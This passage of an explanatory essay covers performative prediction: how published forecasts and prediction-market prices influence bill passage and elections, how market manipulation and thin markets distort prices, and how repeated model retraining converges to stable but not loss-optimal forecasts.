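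LexisNexis labels bills by probability band, so bills just below and just above the 40% boundary have almost the same prospects but different labels. If 38% of the bills just below the boundary pass and 44% of those just above it do, the label is the likely cause of most of the gap. The company would need about 1,000 bills close to each side of the boundary to detect a difference of that size, and the result would apply only to bills with forecasts near 40%. It would also need to have stored the exact probability behind each label and the date clients saw it, not just each bill's features and outcome.

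Forecasting mistakes can also help measure the effect of a published forecast. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and for a short time gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% and that US government bond yields jumped briefly. Little else at the time could explain the jump, so the faulty forecast probably caused it. This is evidence that a forecast can affect traders within minutes, but not that it can affect voters, most of whom had already voted. A seller of bill forecasts could look for similar accidents in its own history, such as a server failure that delayed some updates or a software error that shifted a batch of forecasts. The comparison is fair only if the error had nothing to do with the bills' real prospects.

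Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of an organisation's influence called performative power. It is the largest average change the organisation could cause in the people it affects by choosing a different available action. We can apply the same idea to a bill's chance of passing. A forecaster who now publishes 40% for Bill A could raise its chance from 40% to 70% by publishing 100%, or lower it to 20% by publishing 0%. The larger change is 30 points, so her power over the bill is 0.30. Her power over Bill B is also 0.30, but a high forecast would make that bill less likely to pass.

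The forecaster's power over a bill depends on which actions are open to her. If a contract or an auditor keeps her within five points of her model's estimate, her power over either bill falls to 0.025. Because the measure is the largest possible change, any single experiment gives only a lower limit. A trial that moved forecasts for Bill A from 40% to 45% would show an effect of 2.5 points, a twelfth of the effect she could have if she were free to publish any number.

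## Deciding how far to trust market odds

For many political events, an AI adviser can look up the price on a prediction market as well as make its own forecast. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents means roughly that traders give the event a 40% chance. Meng and Rode used such a price to estimate the Waxman–Markey bill's chances of passing. An adviser might use the price as an input to its forecasts. Its developers might also grade those forecasts against the price, because the price is available every day, while a bill can take two years to pass or fail.

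Both uses treat the price as evidence about the event, but the price can also be a partial cause of the result. It is a published forecast, and people who see it may donate, lobby or vote differently. Economists encountered this problem in banks and stock markets long before mobile betting on elections existed.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

Merton's invented bank failed because of a false rumour, but Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that a sound bank can fail even if nobody believes anything false. Diamond later illustrated the model with an example like this one. A hundred people each deposit $100. The bank invests the $10,000 in projects that double in value if they run to completion but return only their cost if the bank sells them early. It promises $128 to anyone who withdraws early, and 25 of the depositors will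 turn out to need their money early.

If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells $3,200 of its projects. The other $6,800 grows to $13,600, or about $181 for each of the 75 people who waited, which is more than the $128 they would have received by withdrawing. But if all 100 people try to withdraw, the bank can pay only 78 of them in full, and anyone who waits gets nothing. A depositor who expects a run is therefore better off joining it. Waiting becomes the worse choice at the 57th withdrawal, which reduces the payment for waiting from about $129 to $126.

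A trusted forecaster could announce that the bank will survive or that it will fail, and be right either way. A market in the bank's failure could likewise settle near $0 or near $1, and either price would be accurate. For the bill whose supporters pay only if the forecast is at least 50%, forecasts of 20% and 80% would both be correct. In such cases the price is good evidence of what will happen, because it reflects what people expect each other to do, but poor evidence of whether the bank is sound or the bill is popular.

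Diamond and Dybvig's remedy was deposit insurance. Depositors who are sure to get their money back have no reason to run, whatever the forecast.

Real bank runs may depend less on expectations alone than the model suggests. Gary Gorton found in *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988) that American panics before the First World War tended to follow signs of a coming recession. Depositors may still have been watching each other, but bad news seems to have triggered the panics.

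### When traders use the theory

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that economists' theory of option prices helped create the prices it described. An option is a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton extended it. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year.

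According to MacKenzie, prices on the new exchange at first often differed noticeably from those the formula gave. Black sold traders sheets of calculated prices, which they carried onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the figures on the sheets and sold those priced above them, which pushed market prices towards the formula's.

An analyst can check how well the formula fits by working backwards from an option's price to the volatility that would justify it. Volatility, meaning how much the share's price will jump around, is the one number in the formula that nobody can observe directly. If the formula is right, all options on the same share that expire on the same day should give the same volatility. In the late 1970s they roughly did. They stopped doing so after the stock market crash of October 1987, because traders began paying extra for options that protect against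 a crash.

MacKenzie thinks this history supports his view, because the formula fitted well only during a period when traders relied on it. He also suggests that using the theory helped cause its failure. Funds that followed a related strategy, portfolio insurance, sold shares automatically as prices fell, which may have deepened the crash.

The main weakness of MacKenzie's account is that there was no comparison exchange where traders lacked the sheets. Prices might have moved toward the formula's values anyway, because trading became cheaper and traders more experienced during the 1970s. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, found that investors in Johannesburg had priced similar contracts fairly close to the formula decades before it existed. MacKenzie has good evidence that traders used the theory, but weaker evidence that prices would have been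 very different without it.

The same doubt would arise if traders subscribed to an AI adviser. If its forecasts and the market price grew closer each year, the adviser might be improving, or traders might be copying it.

### Prices that prompt a rescue

A price can also lead someone to prevent the event it predicts. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford analysed a central bank that responds to private inflation forecasts. If the bank wants 2% inflation and corrects every expected departure from it, private forecasters should forecast 2% every time. They will be right on average, but the bank can no longer use their forecasts to decide whether to raise or lower interest rates. The forecasters also have little reason to study the economy.

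Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott described a similar difficulty for bank regulators in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). A regulator might want to step in when a bank's share price falls. But if traders expect a rescue, the price won't fall as far, and the regulator may not be able to tell a troubled bank from a healthy one.

Party leaders could face this problem with a market on a floor vote. Suppose that whipping, which means pressing members to vote with their party, adds 30 points to a bill's chance of passing. Leaders want to whip only if the bill would otherwise have less than a 50% chance. If they judge each bill correctly and traders expect them to, the market will price a bill at its chance of passing without whipping when that chance is 50% or more, and at 30 points above that chance when it is lower.

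| Chance without whipping | Do leaders whip? | Final chance and market price |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 60% |
| 40% | Yes | 70% |
| 60% | No | 60% |
| 70% | No | 70% |

A price of 60 cents could mean that the bill is safe or that it depends on whipping. If leaders relied on the price alone and stopped whipping whenever it was above 50 cents, a bill that depended on whipping would fall back to a 30% chance of passing. Traders would then lower the price to 30 cents, the leaders would start whipping, and the chance would return to 60%. No price is accurate for that bill, just as no forecast was accurate for an epidemic that officials always prevent if the forecast is high enough.

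The leaders can resolve the ambiguity in the price if they have some information of their own. Suppose their private head count puts the bill's unaided chance somewhere between 20% and 40%. The 60-cent price fits more than one unaided chance, but the head count rules out all of them except 30%. Bond and his co-authors likewise concluded that a decision-maker's own information makes the market's information more useful.

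Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing if party leaders don't whip votes and a 60% chance if they do. An adviser who sees only the market price would tell a client that the chance is 60%. That is correct if the leaders whip as usual, but it could badly mislead the leaders themselves if it persuades them not to. Checking past prices against results would not reveal this problem, because 60% of the bills priced at 60 cents would pass. Separate prices for the vote with and without whipping might help, though such decision markets have their own problems.

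### How long a false price lasts

Some traders may want the price to be wrong, so that a bill looks hopeless or a candidate looks popular. To find out how long a false price lasts, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on Manifold, where users trade a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points, or do nothing. They then compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down.

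| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders corrected a quarter of the error in the first week, but over half of it remained after two months. Busier markets recovered faster. Where somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours, 51% of the error was gone within a week, compared with 19% in other markets. Markets with an above-median number of traders recovered 33%, and the rest 17%.

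An outside estimate also seemed to help. Prices recovered 47% in a week when the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, and 23% when it didn't. But only 9% of the markets had a matching question on Metaculus, and the difference could be due to chance.

Rasooly and Rozzi built a model that explains why an outside estimate might matter. A trader who sees the price rise can conclude that it is too high and bet against it, or that other people know something and revise her own view. In their simulations, about 40% of a price shock disappeared with 11 traders who never learned from the price, and none of it disappeared when traders believed the price completely. An AI adviser that copies market odds could push traders towards believing the price, if its clients go on to trade.

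These markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and the experiment left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up covered 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Its bets cost $15.72 on average and moved each price by 4 points. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but the effect was still visible six days later.

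Colin Camerer had found much less persistence at the racetrack. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), he bet $500 or $1,000 on randomly chosen horses, then cancelled the bets before the race. Rasooly and Rozzi report that he cancelled after about 12 minutes and that the effect seemed to vanish within about 20. A law professor quoted in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) recalls that other gamblers rushed to back the same horse, but Camerer's own summary is that some followed the money, others bet against it, and the two reactions roughly offset each other.

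Several differences could explain the contrast. Camerer took his money back, while the Manifold bets stayed in place. Racegoers also see similar races every day and probably agree more closely than Manifold traders on what the odds should be. A bill is more like a Manifold question than a horse race, since its outcome may be months away and there may be no comparable bill.

### Do prices snap back?

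The exchanges agree with Camerer. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, told Levy that prices in a busy market "will snap back" after attempted manipulation, because other traders can profit by correcting them. The company studied one case from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, in which a trader put more than $1 million on a candidate. Kalshi says in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* that the money moved the odds for nine seconds.

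That is plausible for a market with many traders ready to take the other side of a trade, but the evidence is a single case that the exchange chose. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated markets with a very rich and biased trader. The trader moved the price roughly in proportion to its share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or were slow to change their minds.

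The exchanges' argument also holds only if the price can't affect the result. In the earlier example, the bill's supporters pay only if the forecast is at least 50%. The contract starts at 20 cents. Someone buys enough to push it to 50 cents, the supporters commit their money, and the contract is now worth 80 cents. Anyone who bet that the price would fall back has lost money on average, and the manipulator has made a profit.

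The market odds on Bill A are safer to trust. If its supporters follow the market and someone pushes the price from 40 to 60 cents, the true chance of passage rises only to 50%. The contract is then overpriced by 10 cents, so traders who understand the bill can sell and expect a profit. Their selling corrects the price because the bill's chance of passing rises by less than its price. This correction can fail where the response function is very steep or jumps.

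A large bet isn't always manipulation. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency exchange for bets on future events, and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Crane and Strumpf (2026) recount in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that the economist Rajiv Sethi suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. An adviser that ignored every sudden price movement would sometimes ignore the best-informed bet in the market.

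### Counting one mistake twice

Prices can also be wrong because traders trust a bad forecast. The clearest example is from election night in 2018, when traders on PredictIt followed an error by FiveThirtyEight. Before the count began, FiveThirtyEight had given the Democrats about a seven-in-eight chance of winning the House, and they did win it.

An adviser who checked both sites during the error would have found that they agreed. Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they could have made different mistakes, and here the traders had probably reacted to the forecast. The adviser should therefore have given the two sources together little more weight than one.

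The adviser's own forecasts can create the same illusion. Suppose a bill's true chance of passing is 40%, regardless of what anyone publishes, and a market prices it at 40 cents. The adviser's model wrongly estimates 50%. Averaging the two would give 45%, halving the error. But if the adviser publishes the 50% forecast first, and traders move the price halfway towards it, the market stands at 45 cents and the average is 47.5%, which removes only a quarter of the error. If the developers then graded the original forecast against the new price, it would seem to be five points off instead of ten.

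Using a price recorded before the forecast went out avoids this, provided that traders hadn't already seen an earlier version.

### The 2026 midterm markets

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the largest test of political prediction markets so far. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that Kalshi's election markets traded over $2.5 billion during the cycle, compared with $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, which included a presidential race. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) counted only congressional races on Kalshi and Polymarket and found about $220 million in trades by the end of September, more than twice the congressional total for the whole 2024 cycle.

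The number of markets grew far faster than the amount of money bet. *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that ACDC counted more than 21,000 markets, up from 463 in 2024. Most were on a candidate's margin of victory, and many had barely traded. The money was concentrated in a few contests, above all the Senate race in Texas.

A small number of accounts also did most of the trading. On Polymarket, the top 1% of accounts produced 70% of the volume in congressional markets. One person can open several accounts, so the true concentration may be higher.

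Kalshi's traders were unrepresentative of voters, but this matters less for accuracy than it might seem. Crane and Strumpf analysed trades on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 election, using data that the exchange supplied. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, but those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets bore no relation to the politics of the places where they lived. These frequent traders set the prices, and they seem to have been trying to make money rather than support a candidate.

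Zitzewitz's *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?* (2026) reached a compatible result. According to Crane and Strumpf, it studied returns from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that markets overpriced candidates of the left or the right. But markets that are unbiased on average can still be badly wrong about a single contest, which may be the only one an adviser's client cares about.

### What it costs to move a price

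Depth, the amount of money that traders currently offer to bet near the going price, shows better than volume how easily somebody could push the price. Volume is a poor guide because a market that handled $1 million last month may have very little on offer this morning.

In August 2026, 87% of Polymarket's congressional markets had traded less than $10,000. ACDC found that $100 would move the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the markets that small with open orders.

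If Bill B's opponents follow an adviser that copies such a market, a supporter could raise the bill's chance of passing by spending $100. The self-consistent forecast is 40%. The supporter's $100 pushes the price down to 35 cents, and the adviser publishes 35%. Fewer opponents mobilise, and the bill's chance rises from 40% to 42.5%. For a supporter with $10 million at stake, those 2.5 points are worth $250,000. If a quarter of the price movement disappears before the opponents decide, as it did within a week on Manifold, the gain is still about $187,500.

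Rothschild and Sethi (2015) similarly noted that manipulating the presidential market on Intrade, an earlier exchange, cost little compared with a national campaign. Markets have grown, but the comparison still applies to thinly traded ones.

A deep market's price is harder to push, but it isn't necessarily correct. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election and, according to Good Authority, found that those with more trading were no more accurate after allowing for the kind of event. In theory, a contract on Harris and a contract on Trump should have cost $1 together, since one of them was almost certain to win, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they didn't.

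### How the odds compared with the results

The markets were right about the overall result of the midterms. They missed some individual contests badly, including a primary earlier in the year.

| Event | Market odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win the House | About 93% before Election Day | Happened |
| Democrats win the Senate | About 74% before Election Day | Happened |
| Republican wins Senate seat in South Carolina | 70% on election afternoon | Did not happen |
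| Favourite wins Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor | 95% | Did not happen |

The first two figures come from Wilson's *The House Won, Sort Of* (2026), the third from Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026), and the last from Fortune (2026). Kalshi's chief executive responded to the criticism over Wisconsin by saying that a 95% forecast leaves the underdog a one-in-20 chance. By the same reasoning, winning bets on the House and Senate don't prove that 93% and 74% were the correct probabilities.

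Larger sets of races are more informative. Breen's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub* cites a Washington Post analysis of hundreds of 2026 primaries, in which candidates priced between 70 and 80 cents won 75% of the time. Polymarket reports that its election markets are 98% accurate a day before the vote, but most congressional seats are safe, so that figure means little without a base rate.

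Timing explains much of the disagreement about who forecast the midterms best. According to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), The New York Times found that the markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign but pulled ahead near Election Day, as forecasts and polls went out of date. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) similarly reports that markets largely beat late polls at picking winners in several key races. Morris reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that his own forecasts were better calibrated than the markets.

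*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found a similar pattern in older markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before an event. Long before an event, they were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones, perhaps because few people want to tie up money for a year to earn a few cents. Lobbyists must often set their budgets months before a vote, when prices are least reliable.

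The 2024 record looks stronger for the markets. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, the four markets without tight betting limits had Brier losses of 0.166 to 0.185 for the presidential race, and three poll-based models had losses of 0.241 to 0.252. But these were daily scores over a month for one election, so they all depended on the same result. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25 whoever wins, while a 58% forecast for Trump had a loss of about 0.18 because he won and would have had a loss of 0.34 if he had lost.

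Kalshi also beat the leading models in the battleground states and in most comparisons of Senate races, though many of those results were correlated. It did worse in 24 House districts where traders had bet less than $250,000 in total, with a forecasting loss of 0.241 compared with 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model. Most markets on bills would presumably resemble those districts more than the presidential race.

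Even an accurate market price may add little to what an adviser already knows. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) argued in September that the markets didn't seem to add much to the polls. In the Wisconsin primary, the polls and the market made the same mistake, so a model that averaged them would have assigned a high probability to the wrong outcome.

### Before using a price

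The following checks take the price of a bill as the example, but most of them apply to elections too.

1. **Read the contract.** It may pay out if the bill passes one chamber, when the client wants to know whether it will become law. The deadline matters too, since a bill can fail to pass by December and still pass in March.
2. **Measure the depth.** Look at the open orders and work out how much money would move the price by five points. Compare this with what somebody could gain from moving it. If $100 would be enough and the bill is worth millions to a company, ignore the price or give it very little weight. An average over several days is harder to push than a single reading, though on Manifold a false price could outlast any such average.
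3. **Find outside sources and check that they are independent.** A base rate, a model trained on past bills and a whip's head count can make different mistakes from the market. A poll that every trader has read probably can't. Keep a price from before the adviser's own forecast went out, and use later prices only with the knowledge that they may contain that forecast.
4. **Ask who acts on the price.** If nobody with influence over the bill follows it, treat it as ordinary evidence. If donors follow it, estimate how much they would spend at different prices. If party leaders follow it, find out whether the price already assumes that they will step in, and tell the client.
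5. **Set the weight from similar markets.** Collect past prices for the same kind of event, at the same distance from the result and with similar depth. Then see which mixture of price and model would have given the lowest Brier loss. A weight learned from presidential markets on the eve of the vote will be too high for a committee bill in March.
6. **Ask whether the adviser's own clients trade.** A client with private knowledge of the votes can make the price more accurate, but an adviser that then reports the price is telling the client what it already knew. A client can also move a thin market in order to change the forecast that its opponents receive. Kalshi bars candidates and campaign staff from trading on their own races, and in August 2026 it disclosed a three-year suspension for a congressional candidate who had done so. An adviser could impose a similar rule on clients who lobby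 on a bill. If it can't, it should require them to disclose their trades and leave out prices from the periods when they were trading.

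## What repeated retraining converges to

A company that sells forecasts for long enough will end up training a new model on bills that its old forecasts influenced. Developers usually retrain a model when its accuracy slips. If it slipped because clients were reacting to the forecasts, they will react to the new model's forecasts too, and its training data will be out of date as soon as it goes into use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave the field its name, showed that repeated retraining converges if people's reactions are smooth and weak enough. The model it converges to can still be far from the one with the lowest loss.

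### Retraining on Bills A and B

Suppose a forecaster covers many bills like Bill A. She trains her first model on years without forecasts, when 20% of such bills passed, and publishes a 20% chance of passage for each one. Some supporters respond by committing money, so 30% pass. She retrains on those results alone and publishes 30%, and then 35% pass. For bills like Bill B, she first publishes 60%, which mobilizes enough opponents to cut the pass rate to 30%.

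| Model | Bill A: forecast | Bill A: share that pass | Bill B: forecast | Bill B: share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.8% | 37.5% | 41.3% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 39.4% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% | 40.3% |

Each retraining halves the distance to 40%. The forecasts for Bill A rise toward 40%, while those for Bill B alternate above and below it, because a forecast that is too high makes the next one too low. Both are within one percentage point of 40% after five retrainings, which would take ten years if the forecaster waited for each two-year Congress to end before retraining.

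By then both kinds of bill have the same forecast, but the early records still show how differently people react to forecasts for each kind. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, if the response function is a straight line, it can be recovered from three successive forecasts. For Bill A, the forecasts 20%, 30% and 35% give a slope of (35 − 30) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.5. The first forecast added 0.5 × 20 = 10 points to the 30% pass rate that followed, so the pass rate would be 20% if the forecast were zero. The self-consistent forecast is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 40%, and the forecaster could publish it after two retrainings. The same calculation for Bill B gives a slope of −0.5 and the same self-consistent forecast of 40%.

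This shortcut requires accurate pass rates. The second change in Bill A's forecast should be 5 points, but with 100 bills per round, its standard error is also about 5 points. Hardt also notes that the calculation can fail if the response changes between rounds, as it might after an election.

### Two ways to be the best model

In the 2020 framework, a model is a list of numbers, θ (theta), such as the weights in a regression. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the mix of features and outcomes that appears once people are reacting to that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a single case z, then its performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

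PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The forecaster doesn't know the distribution map. She can learn about it only by putting models into use and seeing what happens.

For our bills, the model is a single forecast p, the distribution map gives a pass rate of g(p), and the loss is the Brier loss. It helps to separate the forecast that people saw, p, from a forecast q that we grade on the results. The average loss of q on bills that p has influenced is

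L(p, q) = g(p)(1 − q)² + (1 − g(p))q².

In this notation, p is performatively stable if no q makes L(p, q) lower than L(p, p), and performatively optimal if no q makes L(q, q) lower than L(p, p).

If the forecaster has been publishing 40% for Bill A and tests a forecast of 0% on her records, the 0% forecast has a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for her current one, so she will reject it. But if she had published 0%, only 20% of the bills would have passed, and its loss would have been 0.20. An ordinary test on past data can't reveal this, because it scores every candidate on outcomes that occurred under the current model.

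### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- **ε (epsilon), the sensitivity,** limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The theorem measures the gap between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves. Raising a pass rate from 30% to 40% moves 0.1 of the probability from failure (0) to passage (1), a distance of 0.1. For a straight-line response function, ε is the slope without its sign, so it is 0.5 for both bills.
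- **γ (gamma), the strong convexity,** measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Moving a distance d from the best fit raises the loss by at least γd²/2. The average Brier loss rises by exactly d², so γ = 2.
- **β (beta), the smoothness,** limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. The slope of (q − y)² is 2(q − y), which changes by two units for each unit of change in q or y, so β = 2.

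For a single forecast under the Brier loss, γ/β is 1, so the condition is that a one-percentage-point change in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than one percentage point.

In the general argument, the loss can be pictured as a bowl with the best model at the bottom. Changing the model changes the data, which tilts the bowl and moves its lowest point. The lowest point moves at most εβ/γ times as far as the model did. Later papers call this ratio ρ (rho). If ρ is less than 1, each retraining moves the model less than the one before.

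For a single number the proof is short:

1. The loss L(p, q) equals (q − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)). Only the first part depends on q, and it is zero when q = g(p). Retraining therefore replaces the forecast p with the observed pass rate g(p).
2. Let p* be a self-consistent forecast, which exists because g is continuous.
3. If the current forecast is p, the next one misses p* by |g(p) − g(p*)|, which is at most ε|p − p*|.
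4. After t retrainings, the distance from p* is at most εᵗ times the original distance. If ε is below 1, this shrinks towards zero.
5. There can't be a second self-consistent forecast. The two would have to stay the same distance apart after retraining, but step 3 shows that the distance must shrink.

The theorem also bounds how long convergence takes. Retraining ln(D/δ) ÷ (1 − ρ) times is enough to get within a distance δ of the stable model from a starting distance D. With D = 20 points, δ = 1 point and ρ = 0.5, that is six retrainings, though five are enough for the bills.

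Retraining approaches a limit but never quite reaches it, so developers have to decide when to stop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to stop once the updates become small enough. But a model can still be far from the limit when its updates are small. If the slope were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a forecaster who stopped after a one-point change would still be nine points away.

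### Reactions steeper than one for one

Suppose a bill always fails if its opponents mobilise and always passes if they don't, and they mobilise with probability p. Then g(p) = 1 − p, and the slope is −1. A forecaster who starts by publishing 60% will alternate between 60% and 40% forever, although 50% would be correct.

A straight line can't be steeper than that over the whole range of forecasts from 0% to 100%, because the bill's chance of passing would go below 0% or above 100%. The response can be much steeper over part of the range. In the earlier example, opponents never mobilise at forecasts below 45%, always do above 55%, and cut the bill's chance from 80% to 20%. The slope between 45% and 55% is −6. Only a forecast of 50% is correct, and a forecaster who starts one point too high will publish 51%, then 44%, and then alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

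If supporters have the same thresholds and raise a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 80%, retraining does converge, but the final forecast depends on the initial one. An initial forecast of 51% leads to 56% and then 80%, while one of 49% leads to 44% and then 20%. A small error in the first model could therefore determine whether most of these bills pass.

With a single forecast, steepness is a problem for retraining but not for other methods. The forecaster facing the opponents could see that 20% is too low and 80% too high, try the midpoint, and find that 50% is right. Repeatedly halving the interval works for any continuous response function.

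Finding a stable model is much harder when the model has many parameters that affect one another. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists think this problem has no efficient general solution. The result holds even for a squared loss and straight-line responses.

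Developers can make retraining converge by adding a penalty for large predictions. In Hardt's version, a penalty of strength δ divides each new forecast by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever the slope is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. But the penalty also changes the forecast that retraining converges to. With δ = 1, the forecast for Bill A settles at 13.3%, when the true chance is 26.7%. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

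Hardt is more optimistic, because in his basic model the penalised forecasts are proportional to a "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. A client could still use them to rank bills, and a forecaster who knows the slope can convert them back into the correct probabilities. But the ranking is reliable only if people react to every bill in the same way. Bills A and B have stable signals of 20% and 60%, and retraining without a penalty gives them the same forecast. Retraining with δ = 1 ranks B higher, with forecasts of 13.3% for A and 24% for B.

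### Does a legislature meet the conditions?

The assumption of smooth reactions is the most doubtful. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example from Wisconsin schools. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and an earlier study found that students just below the Wisconsin cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it. Similar jumps could occur if lobbyists see only the labels Low, Medium and High, or if a client never spends money on a bill with a forecast below 40%.

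The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption can fail because elections change legislatures, and clients may trust a forecaster more after a few good years. Hardt shows that if the slope changes over time but stays safely below one, the effect of the starting point still fades with retraining. The forecasts may then track a changing value instead of settling on one number.

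Whether retraining converges also depends on the loss. Suppose the forecaster gives yes-or-no forecasts for Bill B and always picks the more common result from the previous round. If she publishes 0%, 60% of the bills pass, so she switches to 100%. Then only 10% pass, and she switches back. Her forecasts never settle, even though the pass rate falls only half a point for each point added to the forecast, because this loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which retraining fails however weak the reactions are. A regression with many features may need an added penalty to have enough curvature. The theorem doesn't directly cover the collections of decision trees in Nay's model, since their parameters can't vary smoothly.

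Finally, the basic theorem assumes unlimited data. If each session has only 100 bills like Bill A, chance will make the forecast vary by five or six points around 40%, however often the forecaster retrains. The 2020 paper showed that retraining on samples stays near the stable model if the samples are large enough, but the number of cases it required grows exponentially with the number of measurements per case. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces the noise by discarding the early models and averaging the later ones. This is practical for a website that retrains every week, but a forecaster who retrains once per Congress would need decades to produce enough models to average.

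### The forecast with the lowest loss

Suppose retraining has converged and the forecaster publishes 40% for both bills. She could still lower her average Brier loss by publishing a number that she knows to be wrong. Setting q = p in the earlier formula gives the performative risk of a forecast:

L(p, p) = g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = g(p) − 2p·g(p) + p².

For a straight-line response g(p) = a + bp, this becomes

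a + (b − 2a)p + (1 − 2b)p².

For Bill A, a = 0.20 and b = 0.5, so the risk is 0.20 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0. For Bill B, a = 0.60 and b = −0.5, so the risk is 0.60 − 1.7p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1.7 ÷ 4 = 42.5%.

| | Forecast | True chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A, stable | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
| Bill A, optimal | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| Bill B, stable | 40% | 40% | 0.240 |
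| Bill B, optimal | 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.239 |

We can see why by writing the risk in two parts:

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

The first part penalizes misjudging the chance. The second penalizes luck, and is greatest when the chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecast of 0% for Bill A adds 0.04 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.24 to 0.16. The forecaster gains by making the bill's fate more predictable, but this harms the supporters, who hear that the bill has no chance when their money could have given it a 70% chance.

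Optimal forecasts push an outcome towards whichever extreme is easier to reach. Both of our bills start below 50%, so both become less likely to pass. If a bill passed 80% of the time with its supporters' money and 30% without it, the stable forecast would be 60% and the optimal one 100%. The direction doesn't depend on what the client or the public wants in any of these cases.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models can't be more than 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For a single forecast under the Brier loss, switching the result from failure to passage changes the loss by at most 1, so L_z = 1. The limit for both bills is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.5, or 50 points. The actual gaps, 40 points for Bill A and 2.5 for Bill B, are within this limit, but the limit is too high to rule out a large gap.

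The limit is more useful when reactions are weak. If money added only 13 points to Bill A's chance, as in Meng and Rode's estimate, the limit would be 13 points. The stable forecast would be 23%, and the bill's true chance would be 23.0%. The optimal forecast would be 18%, and the true chance would be 22.4%. The optimal forecast would understate the bill's chance by about four points, but the true chance would be only 0.6 points lower than under the stable forecast.

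### When retraining finds the worst forecast

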